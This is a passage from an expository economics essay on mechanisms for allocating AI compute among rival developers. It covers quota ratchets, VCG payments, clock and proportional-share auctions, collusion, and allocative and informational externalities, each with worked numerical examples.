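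*The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, also finds that targets rise after good results. But the managers surveyed tended to find their new targets easier, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. So raising targets need not discourage effort if successful managers keep part of the gain.

An authority that bases each developer's next quota on its past use creates a different problem, because developers will use compute they do not need. In the three-developer example, suppose A has 50 thousand accelerators but needs only 40 thousand this quarter because an experiment failed. If it leaves 10 thousand idle, its next quota will be 40 thousand, and it will lose 1.12 in value if its needs return to normal. A will therefore run filler jobs unless they cost more than that. B and C could have gained 0.91 in value this quarter by sharing the spare accelerators.

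Cutting the quotas of developers that become more efficient is no better, because a developer that learns to train the same model with half the accelerators will keep quiet about it. The authority could avoid both problems by fixing quotas for several quarters and letting developers lend out compute they do not need without losing their claim to it.

### Developers too important to cut off

A planner may find it as hard to discipline a failing enterprise as to leave a successful one alone. Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. An enterprise that expects the state to rescue it has little reason to economise or avoid bad projects. Gregory and Harrison trace the problem to Stalin's industrialisation drive and his inability to commit to financial discipline. Producers could break financial rules by arguing that enforcing them would threaten production.

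A government may feel the same way about a national champion, a developer it regards as essential to the country's position in AI. Suppose A is such a developer and expects the government to cover half of what it pays for compute. The authority then has to set the price at 0.15 instead of 0.10 to make demand equal supply. A gets 66.7 thousand accelerators, as many as when it claimed twice its true value and paid nothing.

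Rescues also undermine Weitzman's scheme. If the manager expects planners to forgive half of any penalty, c is effectively 0.3, less than b. Declaring 140 now earns him 10, more than the 8 he still earns by declaring the true 120. An authority that threatens to eliminate weak developers after each round, as South Korea's programme does, has the same problem if everyone knows it would never drop a particular developer.

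### Metering accelerators and judging models

Compute is much easier to track than Soviet trucks were. An authority that runs its own cluster can record which developer used each accelerator and for how long, and it can withdraw access without collecting the hardware. A developer could not hide 63 accelerators in such a cluster the way the transport company hid its trucks, and it cannot store unused accelerator time for later. The authority has less control over accelerators in developers' own data centres, where it depends on inspections and reports.

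Metering can show that an accelerator is busy, but not that its work is useful. A developer that has promised 90% utilisation can reach it with filler jobs, and users of shared computing clusters have found other ways around such rules. Model quality is a better target in principle but harder to measure. If developers know the test in advance, they can train a model to score well on it without making the model much more useful.

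So it matters who does the measuring. According to Gregory and Harrison, Stalin relied on Gosplan for honest reports because, unlike the ministries, it was not responsible for production and had no poor results of its own to conceal. But it was less impartial about its own vehicles, and when inspectors proposed in 1932 to pool misused vehicles in Moscow, Gosplan led the protest that stopped them. An organisation that evaluates models for the authority should therefore not have to compete with developers for the same compute.

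## Payments and auctions that reward truthful reports

Weitzman's bonus scheme could lead managers to report their capacity accurately, but only if reporting a higher capacity did not bring them more inputs. An authority allocating compute uses developers' reports to decide who gets what, so it needs a charge that cancels the gain from exaggerating. The economist William Vickrey found one in 1961.

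Vickrey's idea is easiest to see with a single item. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, the top bid is 10 and the best losing bid is 8, so the winner pays 8. The winner cannot lower this price by bidding less, and bidding more than the item is worth only adds the risk of paying too much for it. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy. The price also equals the value the other bidders lose because the winner took part, since the runner-up would otherwise have received an item worth 8 to it.

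### Charging each developer for what the others lose

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the principle in the early 1970s, and economists call the general version the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves had in mind a conglomerate whose head needs accurate information from the managers of semi-independent units. An authority dealing with developers is in much the same position.

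Each developer reports its value function, and the authority chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. It then charges

payment by i = (the most value the others could have produced with the whole stock) − (the value they produce in the chosen allocation).

In the three-developer example, B and C receive 30 and 20 thousand accelerators. If A were absent, they would receive 60 and 40 thousand. Doubling their compute would be worth 3 ln 2 + 2 ln 2, or 3.47, to them, so A pays that amount. Without B, A and C would share 100 thousand accelerators instead of 70 thousand, so B pays 7 ln(100/70), or 2.50. By the same reasoning, C pays 8 ln(100/80), or 1.79.

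The payments total 7.75, compared with 10 if everyone paid the shadow price of 0.1 per thousand. A pays an average of 0.069 per thousand, B 0.083 and C 0.089. The largest buyer therefore gets the lowest price, which a public authority may find hard to explain to C. The prices differ because A's first accelerators displace uses that B and C value at only 0.05 per thousand, whereas C's first accelerators displace uses worth 0.08.

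The proof that truth is a dominant strategy takes only a few lines. Whatever A reports, its value minus its payment equals

A's true value + the others' reported value − the most the others could have reported without A.

A's report has no effect on the last term, so A wants the allocation that maximises the sum of the first two. The authority chooses that allocation if A reports truthfully. This holds whether or not the other developers' reports are true.

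If A doubles its reported value, it gains 1.44 in value, as it did when compute was free, but its payment rises by 2.03, so it loses 0.59 overall. If A halves its reported value, its allocation falls to 33.3 thousand. It pays 1.44 less but loses 2.03 in value, so it again loses 0.59 overall. In both cases, A's loss equals the total loss that its false report causes the group.

The mechanism also works when the authority gives some work more weight. If it counts C's safety work double, it calculates the others' loss as before and charges C half that amount. C then receives 33.3 thousand accelerators, pays 1.62, and still does best by reporting truthfully.

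VCG also does not require diminishing returns. In the earlier case where C needs 40 thousand accelerators for one training run worth 5, no single price led to the best allocation. Under VCG, C reports the run, receives the accelerators and pays 4.09, the value A and B lose. If the run were worth only 4, C could still get the accelerators by claiming 5, but it would again pay 4.09 and end up 0.09 worse off.

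The proof assumes that A cares only about its own compute. A developer that also benefits when rivals lack compute has a reason to overbid.

### Hurwicz's impossibility result

Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that no mechanism can have every property an authority might want. When people start with some goods and may exchange them, no rule for exchange can give everyone a dominant strategy, always reach a Pareto optimum, and leave nobody worse off than at the start. *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978) describes the last condition as a no-trade option. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, trace Hurwicz's work on mechanisms to the debate over Lange's socialism.

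VCG allocates compute efficiently and makes truth a dominant strategy, but its payments do not balance. Suppose each developer in the example already owns a third of the accelerators, and the authority runs VCG as an exchange. If A stayed away, B and C would now have only their own 66.7 thousand to share. A therefore pays 5 ln(66.7/50), or 1.44, for its extra 16.7 thousand accelerators. B receives 0.34 for giving up 3.3 thousand, and C receives 1.46 for giving up 13.3 thousand. The authority pays out 0.36 more than it takes in. Vickrey himself called this need for a subsidy the "basic drawback" of his scheme. A voluntary pool has no outside source for the money, so its members would have to cover the 0.36 themselves. (Trading in pairs seemed to avoid the problem, but only because it assumed that developers ignore later rounds.)

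If the authority owns the stock, it has a surplus instead, collecting 7.75. The best allocation is worth only 0.69 more than an equal split, and all three developers would prefer free equal shares, A by 1.44 and B and C by 2.81 each. Returning the money in equal parts would weaken the incentive to be honest, because each developer's report affects what the others pay and therefore its own refund.

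The authority can return some of the revenue by giving each developer a third of what VCG would have raised without that developer. These rebates are 1.12 for A, 1.40 for B and 1.76 for C, or 4.28 in all. No developer can influence its own rebate, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy. The authority has to spend the other 3.47 elsewhere, such as on accelerators for university groups.

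A different payment formula would not help much. Ausubel and Milgrom cite theorems by Green and Laffont and by Bengt Holmström showing that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism of its kind that is efficient, makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy and charges losing bidders nothing. No other efficient mechanism that charges losers nothing raises more revenue on average.

Requiring only an equilibrium, rather than dominant strategies, is not enough either. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) explains this with a seller and a buyer of a piano, each of whom knows only their own valuation. The seller gains by overstating her value and the buyer by understating his, so some worthwhile sales never happen. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, the best possible voluntary rule produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's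 by at least a quarter. That rule misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gains, because the trades it misses are the least valuable. Two developers bargaining over a block of compute would be in the same position.

### Training runs that need a whole cluster

VCG has other weaknesses when some bidders need several items together. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay $2 billion for one. Bidders 2 and 3 win and pay nothing. Bidder 2 pays nothing because the other two bidders would get $2 billion of value in total with or without it, and the same reasoning applies to bidder 3.

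Under the same rule, bidders who should lose can profit by lying together. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 each value a licence at only $0.5 billion, so bidder 1 should win. If they each bid $2 billion, they win and pay nothing. One company could do the same by bidding under two names.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems cannot arise if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, as bidder 1 would if it were willing to pay $1 billion for either licence. This condition holds for a single resource with diminishing returns, but not when a developer needs a whole cluster for one training run, so VCG is least reliable where ordinary prices also fail. With five large developers, the authority could probably detect bids under false names, but not an agreement between two real developers to overbid.

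### A clock auction that gives the same result

Bidders may find it hard to report their whole value functions in sealed bids. The auction in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) reaches the same outcome with a rising price. Bidding works as in Lange's procedure, but the payment is different. When the other bidders' combined demand falls below the stock, a bidder "clinches" the difference at the current price and pays no more for those units if the price rises further.

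In the example, B and C together demand 5/p thousand accelerators at price p. Once the price passes 0.05, their demand is below 100 thousand and A has clinched the difference, 100 − 5/p thousand. B starts clinching at 0.07 and C at 0.08.

| Price per thousand | Demand of A, B, C (thousands) | Clinched by A | Clinched by B | Clinched by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100, 60, 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 83.3, 50, 33.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
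| 0.07 | 71.4, 42.9, 28.6 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 62.5, 37.5, 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 55.6, 33.3, 22.2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.10 | 50, 30, 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

When the price rises by a small amount dp, A clinches another (5/p²)dp thousand accelerators at p each and pays (5/p)dp for them. Adding up these payments as the price rises from 0.05 to 0.1 gives 5 ln 2, or 3.47, the same as A's VCG payment. B and C also pay their VCG amounts. If the price moves in steps of 0.01, as in the table, A pays slightly more, 3.73.

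Honest bidding is an equilibrium in this auction but not a dominant strategy, because bidders may see one another's demands and react. If B plans to stop bidding as soon as A reduces its demand, A gains by reducing early. The auctioneer can prevent such reactions by announcing only whether the auction is still open. Okamoto's comment on *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* gives a counterexample to the equilibrium claim and changes the rules so that the claim holds. Ausubel later extended the design to several goods at once, so an authority could sell different kinds of accelerator together.

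### Why a single price invites understatement

A simpler clock auction would raise the price until demand no longer exceeds supply, then charge everyone the final price. Economists call this a uniform-price auction. Its drawback is that a large bidder can lower the price of everything it buys by demanding less.

Suppose B and C bid honestly. If A takes x thousand accelerators, the price per thousand is 5/(100 − x), and A does best by taking 38.2 thousand at a price of 0.081. Compared with taking 50 thousand, A gives up 1.35 in value but pays 3.09 instead of 5, for a net gain of 0.56. Total value drops by 0.29. Under the clinching rule, stopping at 38.2 thousand would save A only 1.06, because it would already have bought the earlier accelerators at lower prices, so A would be 0.29 worse off.

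Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) found that uniform-price auctions often have equilibria in which bidders underbid for their second unit and pay very low prices. Ausubel recounts an extreme example of low bidding from a German spectrum auction in October 1999, in which four mobile phone companies competed for ten almost identical licences. Mannesmann opened with bids of 36.36 million marks per megahertz on five licences and 40 million on the other five. Bidders had to raise by at least 10%, which would bring the cheaper five to about 40 million. T-Mobil bid 40.01 million on those five and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid again, so after two rounds the two largest companies had won five licences each.

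### Bidding for a proportional share

An even simpler rule, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for internet links, needs only one number from each developer. Developer i bids an amount of money wᵢ, pays it, and receives the fraction wᵢ/W of the stock, where W is the total of all bids. This is the proportional rule from the beginning, under which everyone asked for as much as possible, except that developers now pay for their requests.

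With 100 thousand accelerators, the price per thousand is W/100. Developers that take this price as given bid 5, 3 and 2, and receive 50, 30 and 20 thousand. But A's own bid is half of the total, so A can see that bidding less would lower the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, show that in the unique Nash equilibrium, every developer with a positive bid satisfies

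marginal value × (1 − its share of the stock) = price.

A developer with 44% of the stock therefore acts as if accelerators were worth only 56% of their true value to it. Large developers shade their bids the most, so compute moves from A to B and C:

| Rule | Allocation to A, B, C (thousands) | Payments by A, B, C | Total payments | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow price, honest answers | 50, 30, 20 | 5, 3, 2 | 10 | 35.76 |
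| VCG or clinching | 50, 30, 20 | 3.47, 2.50, 1.79 | 7.75 | 35.76 |
| Uniform price, A understates | 38.2, 37.1, 24.7 | 3.09, 3, 2 | 8.09 | 35.47 |
| Proportional bidding, all strategic | 44.0, 32.1, 23.9 | 2.80, 2.04, 1.52 | 6.36 | 35.68 |

Strategic bidding costs the authority more than a third of its revenue but reduces total value by 0.08, whereas an equal split reduces it by 0.69. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the equilibrium always yields at least three quarters of the best possible value if each developer's value rises smoothly with compute, each extra unit adds no more value than the one before, and having no compute is worth at least zero.

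The example breaks the last condition, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero. If A's value were 5 ln(1 + x), and B's and C's values were changed in the same way, the conditions would hold and strategic bidding would yield 99.8% of the best value.

In the worst case, one developer has constant returns and many rivals value each accelerator about half as much. Total value would be highest if the first developer got every accelerator, but it bids only enough to get half of them. With only five developers, the formula in the proof gives a slightly higher minimum of 78%. The bound of three quarters still holds when developers bid separately for several resources, such as accelerators, memory and network capacity, although the rules then need a small change to guarantee an equilibrium.

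Software could calculate developers' bids for them. Zahedi (2022), in *Managing Shared Resources in the Datacenter Era*, designed a market for processor cores that estimates each user's value from how well their job runs in parallel, then optimises the user's bids. However, the value of a frontier training run depends only partly on its speed.

### Whether repeated play finds the equilibrium

The results for proportional bidding describe an equilibrium, which developers have to find. In the example, they get close to it quickly if they start with the price-taking bids of 5, 3 and 2 and each then repeatedly chooses its best bid given the others' last bids. After one revision the bids are 3.09, 2.27 and 1.66, and after three they are all within 0.02 of the equilibrium.

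There is no general guarantee that participants will settle into an equilibrium. In *Instability in the implementation of Walrasian allocations*, Jordan (1986) studied mechanisms whose Nash equilibria are competitive market outcomes. He proved that, under certain regularity conditions, no rule for adjusting strategies over time makes those equilibria stable in every economy of a certain class. A small disturbance may therefore push participants away from equilibrium permanently. The instability of tâtonnement is a special case in which the auctioneer is one of the players.

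Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, avoid this result by assuming that people value goods in money, as developers do in the example. They look for contractive mechanisms, in which any two sets of messages lead to two sets of best responses that are closer together than the messages were, by at least some fixed proportion. The equilibrium is then unique, and a wide range of learning rules lead to it. Proportional bidding behaves this way near the equilibrium in the example, where each revision at least halves the largest error.

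Healy and Mathevet construct such a mechanism for private goods, with payments that balance in every round, even before equilibrium is reached. They prove that a contractive mechanism cannot reach exactly the competitive outcome if each participant sends only one number, so theirs requires two. (Proportional bidding needs only one because it does not fully reach that outcome.) They also show that no mechanism can be contractive if returns may diminish arbitrarily slowly. An authority would therefore have to know roughly how fast returns to compute diminish, as it did when choosing a step size for prices.

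The laboratory evidence mostly comes from experiments on public goods. Healy and Mathevet summarise work by Yan Chen, Charles Plott, Fang-Fang Tang and others, in which people seemed to respond to what the group had recently done. Their behaviour converged in stable mechanisms but not in unstable ones. One mechanism penalises participants for sending messages that differ from the others'. With five participants, behaviour did not converge when the penalty parameter was 1, converged very slowly at 10, and converged rapidly from 30 upwards, the value at which the mechanism becomes contractive.

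Bidders may also play badly even when they have a dominant strategy. In some VCG experiments, people settled on poor equilibria because several reports gave them the same payoff, so they didn't learn to choose the truthful one. In the compute example, lying does lower the payoff, but a small lie lowers it very little. If A overstates its value by 10%, it loses only 0.011. Ausubel cites an experiment in which bidders came closer to their dominant strategy when the price rose in the open than when they submitted sealed bids. AI companies can hire auction specialists, so they would probably need less practice than laboratory subjects, but they may also use those specialists to look for ways around the rules.

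### Collusion among five developers

The most serious practical objection to an auction with about five bidders is that they might agree not to compete. *Bidder collusion* (2006) calls this probably the greatest practical threat to auction revenue.

VCG does not stop developers from colluding to lower their payments. If all three halve their reported values, each still gets the same compute but pays half as much, so the authority collects 3.87 instead of 7.75. They could just as easily agree to divide their values by ten, and they would not have to tell one another anything about their research.

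However, each developer would be tempted to break the agreement. If B and C halve their reports and A tells the truth, A receives 66.7 thousand accelerators instead of 50 thousand. The larger allocation is worth 1.44 more to A, and its payment rises by only 1.01. In a single sealed auction, the others would find out too late to respond. If the authority holds an auction every quarter, they can punish A in the next one, so a small group of regular bidders may well be able to sustain such an agreement.

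An open auction makes this easier, because bidders can signal and retaliate while it is running. Klemperer (2002) considers ending an ascending auction with a round of sealed bids, and calls for stronger antitrust policy in auction markets. The authority can also set a reserve price below which it will not sell. With a reserve of 0.08, halved reports would leave 37.5 thousand accelerators unsold, so the developers would have less reason to understate so much. The authority could sensibly use the market rent for similar accelerators as a guide when setting the reserve.

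How much collusion matters depends on why the authority holds the auction. If bidders only scale down their reports, the compute still goes where it is worth most, but the authority collects less money. An authority that mainly wants a good allocation should worry more about agreements like the German one, in which rivals split what is for sale equally, regardless of how much each of them values it.

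### Unequal budgets and trade secrets

An auction measures what developers can pay as well as what compute is worth to them. Suppose C is a startup that can spend only 1. Under proportional bidding with honest bids of 5, 3 and 1, C gets 11.1 thousand accelerators instead of 20 thousand, and total value falls by 0.33.

A clock auction can help bidders with limited budgets a little. In Ausubel's example of a clock auction for five licences, one bidder clinches three at $65 million, $75 million and $85 million, for a total of $225 million. With a budget of $240 million, it could not afford to submit three sealed bids above $85 million, and would probably lose the third licence to a bidder that values it less. In the clock auction, it can see that its bill will stay within its budget. But clock auctions do not always help, because a rival without such limits may bid up some units just to exhaust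 another bidder's money.

An authority could also let developers pay later out of revenue, or give them credits to bid with, as Google has done internally. Giving each developer a tradable third of the compute might be the most effective remedy. C would then be a seller and would need no cash, although the authority would again face the deficit that Vickrey described.

Developers also have good reason to keep their values secret. A complete value function shows how much a developer expects from its next models, and the authority might share that information or use it to set higher reserve prices later. Postlewaite and Schmeidler note that participants generally prefer to reveal as little as possible. Ausubel imagines a spectrum licence worth $1 billion to the winner and $100 million to the runner-up. If the sealed bids became public, newspapers would report a giveaway and the winner's suppliers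 would raise their prices. A dishonest seller who saw the bids could also insert a false one of $997 million.

A clock auction reveals much less. In the example, the price never rises above 0.1, so A reveals how it values its second 50,000 accelerators but not its first 50,000. The auctioneer can keep individual demands confidential and publish only the total, but this hides little when there are so few bidders. With three bidders, each can subtract its own demand from the total to find the combined demand of the other two. Announcing only that the auction continues is safer and also makes collusion harder.

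### Milgrom's market for compute

A commercial version of these ideas is under development. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan by Auctionomics and OneChronos to open a compute exchange. Auctionomics is the company of Paul Milgrom, who wrote the critique of VCG with Ausubel and shared the 2020 Nobel prize for work on auctions. OneChronos builds trading platforms. Buyers mostly get compute by asking a cloud provider for a quote, which makes offers hard to compare. The exchange would instead hold combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for packages and state which alternatives they would accept. A buyer might prefer Nvidia's B200 chips but accept more hours on older H100s at a lower price, or pay extra for an uninterrupted block of time. AI agents would turn instructions in ordinary language into formal bids. As of September 2025, the companies had hinted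 that the launch was close but had not given a date.

Package bids would suit C, which could offer one sum for 40 thousand accelerators in a single quarter and a slightly lower sum for 20 thousand in each of two quarters. The auctioneer could compare both schedules with what A and B would pay, and C would never have to report a marginal value of zero. With five developers and a few packages each, the best allocation is easy to calculate, but choosing the payments is harder because package bids again allow the zero prices and joint overbidding of the licence example.

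The exchange would also let buyers resell. OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, argues that an asset is worth less if its owner cannot resell it. The companies also hope to add futures contracts, which would let buyers and data centres fix prices in advance. Resale could also help a public authority, because a developer whose experiment fails could sell its remaining time instead of running filler jobs to protect its next quota. But an authority that gives compute away or sells it at a discount would have to restrict resale, because developers could otherwise profit by requesting accelerators they never intended to use.

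## When one developer's compute harms its rivals

The case for VCG payments and clock auctions assumes that each developer cares only about its own compute. Rival AI developers probably also care about who gets the rest. If developer B trains a better model, developer A may lose customers and investors, so A has a reason to buy accelerators partly to keep them from B. Economists call the effect of B's compute on A an allocative externality, because it depends on who receives what.

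A race can also harm people outside it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

### Earning money by not selling

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that other countries would buy them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) describes how both countries rewarded Ukraine for disarming. In 1994 Ukraine got $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and Russia reportedly cancelled debts of about $900 million. The paper analyzes how a seller can earn the most when buyers fear one another's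 purchases.

Suppose an authority has one cluster that it cannot split. The cluster is worth 10 to developer A, 8 to developer B and 6 to developer C, and whoever gets it reduces the payoff of each of the others by 6. In an ordinary ascending auction, B will pay up to 14, because winning brings it 8 and spares it a loss of 6. A outbids B, pays 14, and ends up 4 worse off than if there had been no auction. B and C each end up 6 worse off.

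The authority can earn more by announcing in advance what it will do. If all three developers take part, it will sell only if the buyer's gain exceeds the others' losses. If one stays out, it will give the cluster to the rival that would harm that developer most. A developer that stays out therefore expects to lose 6, and will pay up to 6 to avoid this. A would gain 10 from the cluster but the others would lose 12, so the authority keeps it and collects 6 from each developer, or 18 in total. In general,

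revenue = (the sum of each developer's worst possible loss) + (the largest net gain from a sale, or zero if every sale does net harm).

If the cluster were worth 15 to A, the net gain would be 3. The authority would sell it to A for 21, and B and C would pay nothing, because the outcome they feared would have happened. Jehiel and colleagues prove that no procedure earns the authority more if buyers are free to stay out. A tiny discount for taking part makes joining a dominant strategy.

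Much the same happens when values are private. In a two-buyer example from the paper, each buyer's value and the harm it would do to the other are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller sets a reserve price of 0.75 and charges 0.375 even to buyers with no chance of winning, for an expected revenue of 1.11. Without externalities, the reserve price would be 0.5 and the expected revenue 0.42.

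A government agency that charged developers for not supplying their rivals would be running something close to a protection racket. Developers may also refuse to pay because they doubt the agency's promises. Ukraine could destroy its missiles, but an authority that leaves a cluster idle this quarter can still allocate it in the next.

### Why developers have to report on whole allocations

Suppose each developer in the usual example loses 0.5 ln x for each rival that has x thousand accelerators. A's compute is worth 5 ln x to A but reduces the value to B and C by 0.5 ln x each, so it adds only 4 ln x to the total. B's compute adds 2 ln x and C's adds ln x. The best allocation moves from 50, 30 and 20 thousand to 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3 thousand, and the shadow price falls from 0.1 to 0.07. Keeping the old allocation would give 0.10 less total value than the new one.

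The largest developer, A, gains from this correction because each developer does the same harm per doubling of its compute, but that harm offsets only a fifth of A's own gain, compared with half of C's.

The authority can no longer ask A for a single value for another thousand accelerators, because the value depends on where they come from. At the old allocation, they are worth 0.100 to A if they come from new supply, 0.117 if from B, and 0.125 if from C. VCG also no longer gives developers a reason to report truthfully if they report only the value of their own compute. If B and C report those values honestly, A does best to report 6.25 ln x instead of 5 ln x, because exaggerating also takes compute from its rivals. If all three exaggerate in response to one another, the allocation settles at 51.8, 29.1 and 19.1 thousand accelerators for A, B and C, close to the old allocation.

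A developer's bid can also depend on which rival it expects to win. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) give an example in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, illustrated here with added numbers. A cluster is worth 10 to each of three developers. A and B lose 6 if the other wins but only 2 if C wins, and C loses 4 if either of them wins. If A and B expect to compete with each other in a second-price auction, each bids 16 and one of them wins at that price. If they both expect C to be the main competitor, they bid only 12, and C wins at 12. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the authority cannot predict the result even if it knows everyone's values.

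### When each developer knows its own losses

With VCG payments, reporting truthfully is still a dominant strategy if each developer knows how much it would lose from its rivals' compute. Each developer has to report how much it values every possible allocation, taking into account what the others receive. Developer A would report 5 ln x for its own compute, minus 0.5 ln x for each rival's. Each developer's payment now also covers the harm its compute does to the others.

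To calculate the payments, assume that a developer that gets no accelerators gains nothing and harms nobody.

| Developer | Best allocation (thousands) | Value after losses to rivals | VCG payment | Net result | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.1 | 17.22 | 7.45 | 9.77 | −3.88 |
| B | 28.6 | 6.70 | 5.42 | 1.29 | −3.77 |
| C | 14.3 | 1.62 | 3.75 | −2.13 | −3.87 |
| Total | 100 | 25.55 | 16.61 | 8.93 | |

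A cannot gain by overstating how much B's compute harms it. If A claimed to lose 2 ln x from B's compute, four times the true figure, B's allocation would drop to 9.1 thousand and A's would rise to 72.7 thousand. A would gain 1.66 from the new allocation but pay 2.74 more.

Rivalry makes it harder to get developers to take part. C takes part only because staying out would be worse, and it would prefer that the authority had never allocated any compute. It pays 2.66 for the harm it does to A and B but receives no compensation for the 3.70 it loses because of them. If the authority compensated C for its reported losses, C would exaggerate them. In a voluntary pool where each developer already owns a third of the accelerators, VCG would run a deficit of 0.80, compared with 0.36 without rivalry.

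*Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) first showed that in simpler auctions, a bidder may gain by staying away. Suppose developers A and B have no use for a cluster, but each would lose 8 if developer C bought it, and C would pay 5. Either A or B can block C by paying 5, but each would rather the other did so. If A stays away, B will pay 5 to avoid losing 8, and A will avoid the same loss without paying.

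The reports are also much longer. If the authority hands out compute in ten equal blocks, a developer's own allocation can take only 11 values, but there are 66 ways to divide the blocks among three developers and 1,001 ways to divide them among five. A developer could report a formula, as A does here, but it would need to know a lot about how its rivals will use their compute.

### When only the rival knows how much harm it will do

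Often a developer does not know how much a rival's compute will harm it. Suppose A has a new training method, and only A can tell how many of its rivals' customers it would win. B and C each lose either 0.5 ln x or 1.5 ln x from A's compute. With the larger loss, A's compute adds only 2 ln x to the total, and the best allocation is 40, 40 and 20 thousand. B and C cannot report which loss applies because they do not know, and A would like to claim that it is the smaller one. Economists call this an informational externality, because one developer's information bears on another's value.

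The authority could remove A's reason to lie by charging it 2.12 extra for the larger allocation, which is what the difference is worth to A. But the authority can set that charge only if it knows A's value function. If compute is worth more to A than the authority thinks, A will still claim that its method is harmless.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that this difficulty is general. If even one developer's private information has two or more dimensions and affects the others' values, then except in special cases no system of payments can make truthful reporting an equilibrium that always leads to the best allocation. This holds even if the authority can run a deficit and force developers to take part.

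A choice between two projects shows why. Suppose A can use a block of compute for a consumer product worth s to it or a scientific model worth t, and only A knows s and t. The product harms A's rivals by s/2, so it is better overall only if s/2 exceeds t. The authority can charge A a fee for choosing the product. The projects are equally good overall if s is 2 and t is 1, and also if s is 6 and t is 3, but the fee that leaves A indifferent between them is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The authority cannot tell these cases apart, and if it asks, A will report whichever figures bring the lower fee.

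The problem disappears if only s is private. If everyone knows that t is 1, a fee of 1 makes A choose the product exactly when s exceeds 2, as it should. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that efficient design is possible with one-dimensional information, provided that whatever makes a participant favor one option more over another also makes that option better overall relative to the other. If the product harmed A's rivals by one and a half times s, this condition would fail, because a higher s would make the product more attractive to A but worse overall. Chung and Ely (2019) study efficient auctions in which one bidder's information bears on another's value, but they also assume one-dimensional information.

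An AI developer's private information surely has more than one dimension, since it covers costs, research results and commercial plans. But the theorem assumes that developers' information is independent, which is doubtful for companies that read the same papers and hire from one another. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation would make some efficient designs possible, but the known ones may require enormous payments. An authority that can measure harm afterwards is better off, because it can charge for actual losses and rely less on developers' reports.

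### Whether a competitor's loss should count

So far the total has included rivals' losses in full, which is contestable. Competition law is mostly about effects on customers. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, is typical in this respect. It argues that monopoly power is bad if it raises prices or degrades quality too much, but that it can also be essential for encouraging innovation. By this standard, B's loss of customers to a better model is not a harm, and may be a sign that competition is working.

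An authority that counts competitors' losses can also end up serving the industry's interests over those of customers. A monopolist usually earns more than several competing firms combined, so an allocation that maximises developers' combined profit tends to concentrate the market. Jehiel and Moldovanu warn that this can raise auction revenue while harming customers. In the extended example, too, counting rivals' losses moves compute from the two smaller developers to the largest.

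The opposing argument is that some of A's gain may simply be its rivals' loss. Suppose a fifth of A's 5 ln x is revenue it takes from B and C without making a better product. If the authority counts that revenue as value but ignores the matching loss, it treats a transfer as new wealth and overvalues A's compute. In models of AI races, the prize for being first is likewise a transfer, since somebody will win it however fast everyone goes.

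Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing towards very advanced AI, each of which bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. The three labs together would accept the delay for a cut of just 0.0025. The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 under a rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the contest explains less than half of the extra risk on average, and each lab's neglect of the danger to others explains more.

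Other models have different externalities. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature deployment, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. An article in Lawfare questions whether AI competition is a race, because it has no finish line and rivals quickly copy one another's advances. If that is right, A's compute may help B as much as it hurts B.

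The most defensible rule is probably to count harm to the public in full and, for transfers between developers, to count both the gain and the loss or neither. When a developer's better product causes losses for its rivals, the authority should count those losses only if it also counts what customers gain.

Leaving out competitors' losses is hard because developers' bids still reflect them. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe a theorem by the economist Kevin Roberts that applies when developers can have any preferences over whole allocations. Under it, a rule that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy must maximise a weighted sum of developers' full values, including these losses, plus a fixed bonus or penalty for each allocation. The authority can use that fixed term to include its own estimate of public harm, but can use it to cancel the losses to rivals only if it already knows them.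 In the example, it would cancel them by adding ln x for each developer's compute.

### Caps on any developer's share

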